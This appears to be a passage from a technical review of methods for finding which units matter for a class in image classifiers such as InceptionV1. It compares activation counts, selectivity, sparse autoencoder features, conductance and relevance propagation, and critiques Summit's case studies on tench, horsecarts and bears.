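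### Correcting for other classes with the selectivity index

A common correction for means is the class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

$\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation over the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class.

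If tench is the preferred class of every channel in the table, the frame channel scores 0, since 9 minus 9 is 0. The water channel scores 4/8, or 0.5, the scales channel 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, and the landing-net channel 1.9/2.1, or 0.90. Ranking the channels by this score reverses their order by mean.

The index does not measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit with a mean of 0.01 on tench and 0 on everything else gets a perfect score, although its response may be too weak to affect anything. The index also gives only one number per unit, based on the unit's preferred class. Ranking units for tench requires replacing $\mu_{\text{max}}$ with the tench mean, which can make the index negative for units that prefer other classes.

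A bigger drawback is that the index penalises units that are useful for many classes. A fur channel with a mean of 6 on each of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds and 0.5 on the other 880 classes scores 0.68, even though the network may depend on it for all 120 breeds. A channel with a mean of 6 on a single breed and 0.5 on every other class scores 0.85.

In an extreme case, a classifier could distinguish all 1,000 classes with just ten units that are each either on or off, since they have 1,024 possible combinations. Each unit would be on for about half the classes and have a selectivity of about 0.33. Setting any one of them to zero would make nearly every class indistinguishable from another. So a unit can have low selectivity and still be indispensable, and only ablation can show how often real networks have units like this.

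### Different kinds of photograph in one class

Comparing a class with other classes doesn't account for differences within it. *Feature Visualization* points out that a dog classifier has to recognise both close-ups of faces and wider shots in profile, which look quite different. A unit that responds to only one of these views can have a low average activation across the class.

Vu and colleagues found that neuron 322 in a middle layer of Inception-v3 is active on one group of goldfish photographs and inactive on another. The first examples they drew show a single fish in one group and a shoal in the other. Neuron 305, in the same layer, separates photographs of a single bee from those dominated by a large flower or a bunch of flowers. Neither neuron is among the most active for its class, so a ranking by activation would miss both.

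Their method, NeuCEPT, looks for neurons that carry information about the class score. Ideally, it would find the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose activations predict the score as well as the whole layer's do. Finding this set exactly is impractical, so Vu and colleagues use a statistical procedure called Model-X Knockoffs. It creates a synthetic copy of each neuron's activations that has the same statistical relationships with the other neurons but no connection of its own to the score. A neuron is selected only if it is sufficiently more informative than its copy. An uninformative neuron is about as likely to appear less informative than its copy as more informative, so the number of neurons that appear less informative gives an estimate of how many appear more informative by chance. NeuCEPT then clusters the images of the class by the activations of the selected neurons.

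Vu and colleagues tested whether these clusters match real differences in how a network works. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as odd or even. The retrained network had probably kept some of what it had learned about individual digits. NeuCEPT's clusters for "even" matched the original digits best when there were five clusters, one for each even digit. A network trained only to distinguish odd from even from the start gave different results.

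The evidence from Inception-v3 is illustrative and weaker. Vu and colleagues set the target precision there at 0.6, which allows up to 40% of the selected neurons to be false positives on average. In the digit experiments, they compared NeuCEPT with four gradient-based methods for estimating contributions, but did not compare it with activation counts or means. The goldfish and bee neurons show that an activation ranking can miss a unit that divides a class, but they don't show how often this happens. A unit that distinguishes one fish from many may also be unnecessary for recognising either.

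To keep such units, a program could first cluster the goldfish photographs by their activations, as Bäuerle and colleagues do for whole datasets. It could then count the most active channels in each cluster separately, though each count would use fewer images.

### Activation Atlas

Another approach is to average similar activations, regardless of class. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this for InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and picked one random position in each, avoiding the edges because of boundary effects. At that position, they recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer as one list of numbers. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the million lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell,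 and generated a synthetic image for each average.

The resulting atlas shows which channels are active together. In mixed4c, for example, one region contains animals' heads, another contains fur and backs, and a third contains feet on various kinds of ground. Summit's counts lose these combinations, because two channels can each have a count of 50% for a class whether they are active on the same photographs or on different halves of the class's photographs. But the atlas doesn't rank individual channels, and averaging within a cell can hide differences just as averaging within a class can. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features.

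Hohman and colleagues criticised the atlas for relying on random sampling and for ignoring the connections between layers. Sampling matters more for rarer features. A million samples include about 1,000 from a class with 1,300 training images. If a feature covers 5% of the positions in those images, about 50 samples contain it. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 samples were often enough, but only about five of those would contain this feature, and they could easily be lost when the samples in a cell are averaged.

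### Units that respond to several things

Carter and colleagues also found "multi-use" features, which respond to different things that look alike. One responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images, and the classification changed to the intended class for about two in five images.

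A polysemantic unit of this kind causes two problems for a ranking. It can have high counts for both "baseball" and "great white shark", and the counts don't show that it responds to different things. Within one class, a count also adds up responses to everything the unit detects, including things in the background.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by encoding each feature in a combination of units. A feature can then be strong while each of its units is only moderately active. Counting the top channels may miss all of these units, even if the network relies heavily on the feature.

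This may be worse for most units in larger networks, according to *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026). They looked for what they call Rosetta Neurons, which are neurons with matching activation patterns in separately trained models. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart by correlation. For vision models, they used 50,000 generated images spread evenly over the ImageNet classes and compared models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

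The number of Rosetta Neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest vision model to the largest, the total grew about fifteenfold, from 40,000 to 600,000. That implies four to seven times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share fell by more than half.

Dravid and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. In larger OpenCLIP models, the answer was yes for a larger share of Rosetta Neurons and a smaller share of other neurons. A ranking of raw units in a large model could therefore include some that are easier to interpret than any in a small model, along with many more that are harder to interpret.

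GPT-5.4's judgement is only a proxy for selectivity, as Dravid and colleagues acknowledge. A unit can look consistent in its top 20 images and still respond moderately to unrelated things. GPT-5.4's judgement also differs from the class selectivity index, since a unit that responds only to fur can be active for 120 breeds.

### Ranking sparse autoencoder features

If units are polysemantic, one could rank something other than units. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $x$ at one position and rewrites them as a longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original activations:

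$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned, and ReLU is the rectifier. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalising large values in $z$, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, converts 768 activations per image patch into 8,192 features. The features can replace channels in any of the summaries above.

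*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e of InceptionV1. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as its layer has channels and keeps only the 32 strongest at each position. Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right, parts of animals and particular kinds of dog. In mixed4d, features for animal parts typically drew 40% to 60% of their weight from the 5×5 branch and the rest from other branches. A ranking of raw channels would split such a feature across many entries.

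Several studies have measured whether the features are more specific to single concepts than the original units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, as measured by a separate image network. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, wider and sparser autoencoders found more units that respond to a single concept. The pattern was similar with either of two image networks, but such a score still depends on how the network measures similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither a second network nor concept labels, and applies it to DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2.

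The result closest to a class ranking comes from *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies how a vision-language model represents ImageNet classes. It takes steering vectors, directions that shift the model's activations from one class towards another, and approximates each one as a combination of autoencoder features. Fewer than 100 features approximated a vector well, and as few as 20 steered the model about as well as the original vector. The chosen features were active on images of the corresponding classes. This is better evidence of importance than a high count, because the features changed the model's behaviour. It shows that a small set of features is enough to shift the model, but not that the model needs each of them to recognise the class.

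Autoencoders also introduce choices of their own:

- **Type of autoencoder:** Each type makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged among the activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares four types on ten ImageNet classes, and one of them, SpaDE, separated the classes well and found features for hands and the fins of fish. Another type may give a different list of features to rank.
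- **Training data:** To save computation, Bozoukov trained on the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, since most of the others show background. The maps in these layers have 196 positions, so this leaves out about 95% of them. Features for water or grass, which a network might use as spurious evidence for a class, could be underrepresented.
- **Dead features:** Some features are almost never active. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder for a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million features were in use.
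- **Reconstruction error:** Any information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the ranking, even if the classifier uses it.

Bozoukov doesn't rank features by class or test whether predictions depend on them. A useful comparison would rank features and raw channels for the same classes in the same network, then remove the top-ranked ones from each list and measure how much accuracy falls. Removing a feature could have little effect on accuracy even if the feature is easy to name.

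### Storage and sample size

How easily each of these choices can be revisited depends on what the program saves. For 1.2 million photographs and the 832 channels of mixed5a, the maxima take about 4 GB at 4 bytes per value. The full 7×7 maps take 49 times as much, about 196 GB. For all nine layers, the maxima take about 26 GB and the full maps about 6 TB, far more than the 504 GB of memory in the workstation that Hohman and colleagues used.

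Anyone who has saved the maxima can switch from counts to means over images, or from true to predicted labels, without running the network again. Switching from the maximum to the mean over positions requires the full maps or a new run. Saving the maximum, mean and standard deviation of every map in mixed5a would take only 12 GB and cover most of the options.

Sparse autoencoder features need more space if a program saves every zero. With Bozoukov's settings, an 832-channel layer would have 13,312 features, and saving only each feature's maximum for each image would take 64 GB. But at most 32 features are active at each position. Saving only those, with 4 bytes for the value and 4 for the feature's number, would take about 15 GB for all 49 positions. This keeps the locations and takes less than a tenth of the space of the original channels' full maps.

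Using fewer images saves space too, but it makes the scores noisier. If a channel is among the most active on a share $p$ of a class's images, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images. For a share of 50%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,300 images and 7 points with the 50 validation images. Bäuerle and colleagues used 1% of the training images for most of their ImageNet experiments, or about 12 per class. That may be enough for clustering, but a class count from 12 images would have a standard error of 14 points.

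These figures help in judging the claim by Hohman and colleagues that Summit's settings made little difference as the number of images grew. More images make a difference between marking rules easier to see. Suppose two rules give a channel true rates of 50% and 58% for tench. With 50 images, the 8-point gap is about as large as the standard error of either rate, so it could easily be mistaken for noise. With 1,300 images, the gap is nearly six times the standard error.

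The top few channels may still rank in the same order under both rules, especially if they are far ahead of the rest. Hohman and colleagues may have seen something like this, but testing it would require ranking the channels under several settings with the same images and reporting how much the lists overlap. Even perfect overlap would show only that the ranking is stable, and the frame channel would still come first in a stable ranking unless someone removed it.

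## Aggregating contributions to the prediction

Summit leaves out the weights that turn activations into class scores, so a channel can rank high for a class even if its weight is near zero or negative. Several methods therefore estimate how much each unit contributed to the class score on each photograph, then aggregate these contributions over the class.

### Weight times activation

In the last layer of InceptionV1, channel $j$ contributes exactly $w_{cj}a_j$, its weight times its mean activation, to the score for class $c$. The table gives invented values for three channels on photographs of tench, many of which show the fish lying on grass. The constants $b_c$ are zero.

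| Channel | Activation | Weight for tench | Contribution to tench | Weight for goldfish | Contribution to tench minus goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 8 | −0.5 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| Fins | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Olive skin | 3 | 3 | 9 | −1 | 12 |

The grass channel is the most active, but it lowers the tench score by 4. Training could produce such a weight if grass were more common in photographs of other animals. Fins rank first by contribution, but they add the same 10 to the goldfish score, so they don't help tell the two fish apart. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and the tench and goldfish scores differ mostly because of the olive skin.

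The weights are the same for every photograph, so a channel's average contribution over a class is its weight for that class times its average activation. Multiplying each class mean for mixed5b by the corresponding weight therefore gives the average contributions. This doesn't work with the maxima that Summit saves, because the last layer uses the mean of each map. The Salient ImageNet project uses the product of weight and average activation to choose which units to show to people.

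Even an exact contribution can be misleading if a channel is always active. A channel with an activation of 9 on every photograph and a weight of 1 adds 9 to the tench score whether or not the photograph shows a tench, just as adding 9 to the constant $b_c$ would. One remedy is to measure the contribution relative to a reference activation $a_j'$, as $w_{cj}(a_j - a_j')$. If the reference is the channel's average activation over all classes, this channel's contribution is zero.

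### Gradient times activation

In earlier layers, no single weight connects a channel to a class score. A program can use the derivative of the score instead. For a channel with activation $a_p$ at position $p$, gradient times activation is

$$\sum_p a_p\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_p}$$

One backward pass gives these derivatives for every unit in every layer, for one image and one class. In mixed5b, the result equals weight times activation.

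A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which can be quite different from the effect of the whole activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) give an example of saturation in *How Important Is a Neuron?* Suppose a unit's activation is $y = 2x$ and the network's output is $\min(y, 1)$. (The paper's formula has a maximum, but only a minimum saturates as they describe.) With an input of 1, the activation is 2 and the output is 1. A small change in the activation does not affect the output, so the derivative and gradient times activation are both zero, although the output came entirely from this unit.

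The product of gradient and activation can also be too large. If the output is $\max(y-1, 0)$ and the activation $y$ is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the derivative is 1, so the product is 1.1, or eleven times the output. In their version of this example, Dhamdhere and colleagues put the input just below the threshold, where the derivative is zero, but the problem does occur just above it.

### Conductance

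Dhamdhere and colleagues' solution, called conductance, adds up the effects of many small changes between a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and the photograph $x$. It extends Integrated Gradients, which does the same for pixels. The conductance of unit $y$ is

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

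where $F$ is the class score and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ brightens from black to the full photograph. At each level of brightness, $\partial y/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with the pixel, and $\partial F/\partial y$ is the rate at which the score changes with the unit. Their product is the part of the pixel's effect that passes through this unit. The integral averages the product over all levels of brightness, and $(x_i - x_i')$ multiplies it by the pixel's total change. The sum then adds up all the pixels. To get the conductance of a channel, one adds up the conductances of its positions.

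Summing over the pixels first simplifies the formula, because the terms $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ add up to the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the image brightens. A program can therefore approximate conductance by brightening the image in small steps, multiplying the change in activation at each step by the derivative of the score with respect to the activation, and adding up the results.

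This fixes both examples. In the first, the activation goes from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 until the activation reaches 1 and zero after that, so the conductance is 1, the same as the output. In the second, the derivative is zero until the activation reaches 1, so only the last 0.1 counts.

Conductance also satisfies completeness, which means that the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score. In the last layer, each unit's conductance is $w_{cj}(a_j - a_j')$, where $a_j'$ is its activation on the baseline.

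The choice of baseline can change the ranking. Suppose a mixed5b channel has a weight of 3 and an activation of 4 on both a tench photograph and a black baseline image. Its conductance is zero, although its weight times its activation is 12. With a grey baseline image that gives the channel an activation of 1, its conductance is 9. Both conductances are valid because they compare the photograph with different baselines, but a ranking of tench channels has to use one baseline.

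### Choosing the set of images

Conductance applies to one photograph, so a class score requires a separate averaging step. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, made the set of images part of the definition:

$$\chi_j(f,P) = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The definition divides the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, $h$, computes the layer's activations $z$ from the image $x$. The second part, $g$, computes the quantity the researcher wants to explain, written $f$ as a function of the image. $P$ is the distribution of images. If $P$ gives equal weight to the 1,300 photographs of a class, the influence of unit $j$ is its average derivative over those photographs. $P$ can also be a single photograph, the whole dataset, or the darker versions of one photograph that Integrated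 Gradients uses.

The quantity $f$ can be the output for one class or the difference between the outputs for two, as in the last column of the table. Leino and colleagues tried both on a photograph of a sports car with VGG16, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The two units with the most influence on "sports car" corresponded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they used "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential unit corresponded to the hard roof.

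They also prove that this average derivative is the only measure of an input's influence that satisfies three axioms, and they extend the proof to internal units by adding two more axioms. One axiom requires the influence over a mixture of image sets to be the corresponding mixture of influences. If 70% of tench photographs show hands, the influence over the class must be 0.7 times the influence over photographs with hands plus 0.3 times the influence over those without. Means satisfy this axiom, as do Summit's counts when divided by the number of photographs. Medians and other quantiles generally violate it, which is a reason to avoid them. But it isn't decisive, since a high quantile can reveal a unit that matters only for a minority of the class, which a mean can hide.

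Unlike conductance, influence does not account for how active a unit is. In the last layer, a unit's influence on a class score is its weight for that class. A wheel channel with a weight of 4 for "tench" would rank above all three channels in the table even if it were never active on a photograph of a tench.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. For example, if a unit's activation is $-x$ and the output equals that activation, an input of 1 gives an output of −1. The unit's influence is +1, but its conductance is −1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, not how much of the output came from it, so the influences needn't add up to the output. Both values are correct for their own purpose, but conductance is the better starting point for finding units that a prediction needs. Setting this unit to zero raises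 the output by 1, as a contribution of −1 suggests.

### Do photographs in a class agree?

An average contribution is most useful if the units that matter for one photograph of a tench also matter for other photographs of tench. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) measured this for gradients in *Choose Your Neuron*. They used VGG-16 trained on 50 animal species, and ranked the channels in the last convolutional layer by the derivative of a class score with respect to each channel, averaged over positions. They compared these rankings across 10,000 randomly selected images using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.817 for images of the same class and 0.076 for images of different classes.

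These figures support averaging, but they cover only the gradients, not the activations. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the consistency comes partly from the rectifiers, which make the network piecewise linear. Images in the same linear region have identical gradients, and two images of the same class are more likely to share a region. In mixed5b of InceptionV1, the gradients depend only on the weights, so their correlation within a class would be exactly 1 even if every image activated different channels.

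Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the gradients were only weakly related to image content, and that they could compute useful gradients for a class from unrelated ImageNet photographs. The high correlation within a class therefore reflects the choice of class score more than what the photographs have in common. Testing whether contributions are stable would require repeating the comparison with gradient times activation or conductance.

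Leino and colleagues compared class averages with individual images more directly. They set units in VGG16's first fully connected layer to zero in order of influence, and recorded how quickly the output for the predicted class fell. They ranked the units either by influence on the individual image or by average influence over its class. Across five randomly chosen classes, the two rankings worked almost equally well. When they removed pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, the class average did much worse than the individual rankings, which makes sense because the object is in a different place in each photograph. They also found that units selected by average influence were better detectors of a single class than units selected by average activation.

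Dhamdhere and colleagues tested class-level scores on InceptionV1. They chose four groups of five classes, such as five dog breeds or five kinds of boat, and used about 30 photographs per class to compute average scores for each channel. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of only the top-scoring channels and tested it on about 20 other photographs per class. With five channels, the classifier's accuracy over the four groups was 69% when they ranked channels by conductance, 57% by gradient times activation, 49% by influence and 47% by activation. With 20 channels, the accuracies were 88%, 84%, 73% and 60%, in the same order.

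With at most 400 test photographs, the difference between conductance and gradient times activation at 20 channels is small enough to be due to chance. Conductance's advantage over activation is much larger. However, the test measures whether the selected channels carry information about the class, and a new classifier can use information that the original network ignores.

### Relevance propagation

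Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the class score without a baseline image. It starts at the output and works backwards, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it supplied to the next layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule, which in one line is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

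Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the later layer, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the earlier one, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The fractions for each later unit add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

For example, the fins channel in the table has a relevance of 10 for "tench". Suppose its activation of 5 comes from two earlier channels, with edges supplying 6 and fur supplying −1. The edges channel then gets 6/5 of the relevance, or 12, and the fur channel gets −1/5, or −2. Gradient times activation gives the same values here, because the fins channel's weight of 2 doubles each contribution. The two methods agree in any network with rectifiers and no constants, provided the basic rule is the only one used. In practice, researchers combine several modified rules for different layers, so the rankings can differ.

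Achtibat and colleagues' extension, Concept Relevance Propagation, separates the contributions of individual channels within a heatmap. To study one channel, the program sets the relevance of all the others in its layer to zero, then continues propagating relevance back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows where the channel's contribution came from, and its values sum to the size of that contribution. The computation takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass.

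They also use relevance to choose the photographs that illustrate a channel. In a version of VGG-16, several channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The photographs with the highest activations suggested that these channels detect white strokes, but those with the highest relevance showed that the network mostly uses them to detect writing.

Channels with similar activations can have opposite contributions. Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of channels in the same kind of network that all respond to buttons. On a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons raised the "remote control" score, while a channel for keyboard keys lowered it. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were roughly reversed. A fourth channel was active on both but contributed almost nothing to either score, although it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

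Counting activations could rank all four channels highly for "remote control", and NeuroCartography could easily put them together, since it groups channels that respond to the same images in the same places. The detailed comparison covers only one hand-picked cluster, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### SemanticLens and iERFs

Two more recent systems use contributions alongside descriptions of what the units detect. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) still uses activations to find out what a unit responds to. For each unit, the program collects the photographs that activate it most, typically 30, and crops them to the part that matters for the unit. It converts each crop into a list of numbers with a model such as CLIP, which can also convert text, and averages the lists. A user can type "hand" and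 find the units whose averages are closest to the list for that word.

To find out whether a prediction uses those units, SemanticLens computes their relevance with Concept Relevance Propagation. Someone checking for spurious features could search for units that detect hands and keep only those that contribute to "tench". The descriptions are less reliable for polysemantic units, because the average of several unrelated things may not be close to any of them.

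Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, replace single channels with the list of all the channels' activations at one position. They pair each list with a map of the pixels that produced it, which they call an instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF. In a convolutional network, they build this map layer by layer from sharing ratios. If an earlier position supplies part $\hat v_i$ of a later list $v$, its sharing ratio is

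$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat v_i \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is large if the part is large and points in the same direction as the whole. The ratios for each later position add up to one.

The framework also uses contributions to choose which position to take from each photograph. Activation Atlas chose the position at random, so it included a lot of background. Kim and colleagues choose it with probability proportional to its contribution to the output. They group the resulting 50,000 lists in each layer into concepts and link them in a graph.

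This graph resembles Summit's, but its links can be negative. To compare several ways of computing the links, Kim and colleagues removed or added concepts in one layer of a ResNet50 network, in order of estimated importance, and measured the effect on a concept in a later layer. Across 100 photographs, Integrated Gradients gave the sharpest changes. Adding only the positive concepts sometimes produced a stronger response than adding all of them, because the rest suppressed the later concept, an effect that Summit's links do not capture.

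In a vision transformer, the position where a feature is most active can be far from the pixels that caused the activation, because each layer mixes information from the whole image. Kim and colleagues tested this for sparse autoencoder features in CLIP by adding patches of a photograph to a blank image. The feature's activation generally recovered faster when they added patches in order of their contribution to it than in order of how active the feature was at each patch. One feature was most active in apparently arbitrary places, but the patches that contributed most showed either groups of three things, such as two dogs and a person, or the digit 3.

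### Correlation with the class score

Another approach, which doesn't require derivatives, is to look for channels whose activations vary with the class score across photographs. Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021) rank channels this way in *PCACE*. For one channel and one class, they run 300 photographs through the network and record the whole activation map and the class score for each. Principal component analysis then compresses the maps into fewer numbers. A second algorithm, Alternating Conditional Expectation, finds curves that transform these numbers and the class score to maximize the correlation between them. The channel's importance is the absolute value of that correlation, from 0 to 1.

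PCACE can detect nonlinear relationships, and it uses the whole map instead of only its mean or maximum. But a correlation doesn't show that the channel affects the score, since both may depend on something else in the photograph. The absolute value also gives the same rank to channels that raise the score and channels that lower it. PCACE also misses constant contributions. If the fins channel had an activation of 5 on every tench photograph, its correlation with the score would be zero, although removing it would lower the score by 10.

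In the first layer of ResNet-18, the second-ranked channel for "Egyptian cat" responded to things next to the cat, while a channel that responded to the cat itself ranked last. Casacuberta and colleagues saw the same tendency in other classes and in VGG-16, where most top channels responded to edges or secondary objects. This could mean that the network uses the background, or that the background varies more between photographs of cats than the cat does.

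They also found no correlation between a channel's PCACE score and its mean or maximum activation. However, they measured those activations on a synthetic image of each class, not on photographs, so the result is weak evidence about rankings like Summit's. They left comparisons with other measures of importance to future work.

### Costs and errors

A forward pass gives the activations of all units at once, but the gradient-based methods and relevance propagation also need a backward pass for each class score. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, they need 1.28 million backward passes to compute contributions to the labelled class only, and 1.28 billion for all 1,000 classes. Conductance multiplies this by the number of steps between the baseline and the photograph, so with 50 steps the labelled classes alone would need 64 million backward passes. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited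 one of their ImageNet experiments to 100 photographs because their implementation was too slow for more.

Averaging can also hide contributions with opposite signs. If a unit adds 6 to the tench score on half the photographs and subtracts 6 on the other half, its average contribution is zero, even though it affects the score on every photograph. This can't happen with weight times activation in mixed5b, because the activations are never negative and each unit's weight is fixed. Earlier units can affect the score through several paths, so their contributions can change sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that this was rare in a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where almost all of the 256 filters contributed only to positive or only to negative sentiment across about 4,000 sentences. Their result doesn't establish that sign changes are rare in image classifiers. Averaging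 the positive and negative contributions separately, as CNNVis does for weights, avoids the problem.

A more basic difficulty is that a unit's contribution may not predict how the class score changes when the unit is set to zero. Suppose two identical units $u$ and $v$ each have an activation of 1, and the class score is $10\min(u+v, 1)$. The score is 10 and stays there if only one unit is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are.

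| Score for each unit | Value | Effect of removing one unit | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | Correct | Predicts no loss instead of 10 |
| Conductance | 5 | Predicts a loss of 5 instead of 0 | Correct |

The conductances assume that both activations are zero at the baseline and rise together at a steady rate. If one predicts the joint effect by adding the individual scores, no single score per unit could be right in both cases. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that conductance tracks the effect of removing single channels much better than activation does, but overlap between units limits how accurate any such score can be.

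The watermark on the safe is a real example of a contribution that the prediction didn't need. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. These channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but they were not decisive, because the network could also use other features.

### Using contributions in Summit

As Hohman and colleagues acknowledge, Summit could start from relevance scores instead of activations, but it would still have to combine them over thousands of photographs. The same is true of every method here that scores one image at a time, and Leino and colleagues' definition also includes an average. Activations are still not a good substitute for contributions, because they leave out the weights, and adding more photographs doesn't change that.

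Changing the score would also require changing Summit's marking rule. The share rule divides each channel's value by the total for its layer, which only makes sense if no value is negative. In the table, the contributions to "tench" are −4, 10 and 9, with a total of 15. The fins channel would have a share of 67% and the olive-skin channel 60%, which add up to more than 100%. A program could instead mark the largest positive and negative contributions separately and keep two counts for each channel. The grass channel, which ranks first by activation, would then have a high count only for negative contributions to "tench".

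## What case studies and human judges found

Hohman and colleagues used Summit to look for classes that InceptionV1 represents in unexpected ways. In each case study, they started from a list of highly active channels and made a claim about how the network recognises a class.

### Tench and lionfish

Hohman and colleagues went through the graph for "tench" from the first layer upwards, using the synthetic images and example patches to work out what each channel detects. The early layers had no channels for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d, and these responded only to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. Many of the example patches showed fingers around a fish. The researchers then looked at the training photographs of tench and reported, without giving a count, that most show a person holding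 the fish, presumably just after catching it.

For comparison, they chose lionfish, which have venomous spines and which people don't normally hold. The lionfish graph had no channels for people and few for parts of fish. It had many for textures such as stripes and quills, which fed into a late channel for orange fish in water.

This comparison shows that, unlike the frame channel, the people channels are not active on almost every photograph, because they would then have appeared in the lionfish graph too. But Hohman and colleagues also describe the tench prediction as "dependent on" a feature for hands holding fish. The comparison doesn't show this, because a hand channel, like the grass unit in the zebra classifier, could rank high without affecting the tench score.

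Setting the hand channels to zero or showing the network hands without a tench would test the claim. Hohman and colleagues report no such test and no user study, though they presented Summit to researchers at industry and government laboratories and discussed plans for long-term studies. Summit prompted the researchers to look for the hands, but anyone who had looked through fifty tench photographs would have noticed them without it.

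### Horsecarts, bears and zebras

For each layer, Summit also draws a map that places classes with similar counts close together. Hohman and colleagues noticed some classes move far from one layer's map to the next. "Horsecart" starts near harvesters, threshers and snowploughs, moves to bison, wild boar and oxen in the middle layers, and returns to the machines at the end. The class's graph includes channels for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and horses wearing saddles and gear. The researchers take this as a sign that the network treats a horsecart as a mixture of animal and machine.

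That may be right, but similar counts don't show why two classes are similar. Bison and oxen are animals, like the horse pulling a cart, but all three also often stand on grass. The researchers also picked out horsecart because it moved so much. Repeating the analysis on each half of its photographs would show whether the movement is stable.

The graphs for "black bear" and "brown bear" are closer to what one would expect. They share many channels in mixed4c and diverge towards the output, where separate channels respond to black fur, brown fur and each species' face. Hohman and colleagues conclude that InceptionV1 appears to distinguish the species by colour, though they stress that this is only one example. Some American black bears have brown coats, so photographs of them could test this conclusion. If the network relies mainly on colour, it should classify many of them as brown bears.

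For zebras and green mambas, the graphs have only a few important channels in the middle layers. Hohman and colleagues suggest that these channels might be enough to predict the class and propose building a classifier from the most active channels for each class. Even if such a classifier worked, InceptionV1 itself might not rely on those channels.

### Asking crowd workers about units

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people judge what the top-ranked units for each class detect. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered slightly to mislead it. Units in such networks tend to be easier to interpret. The last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. For each class, Singla and Feizi took the training images that the network assigned to it, averaged each unit's contribution (weight times activation) over those images,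 and kept the five units with the highest averages.

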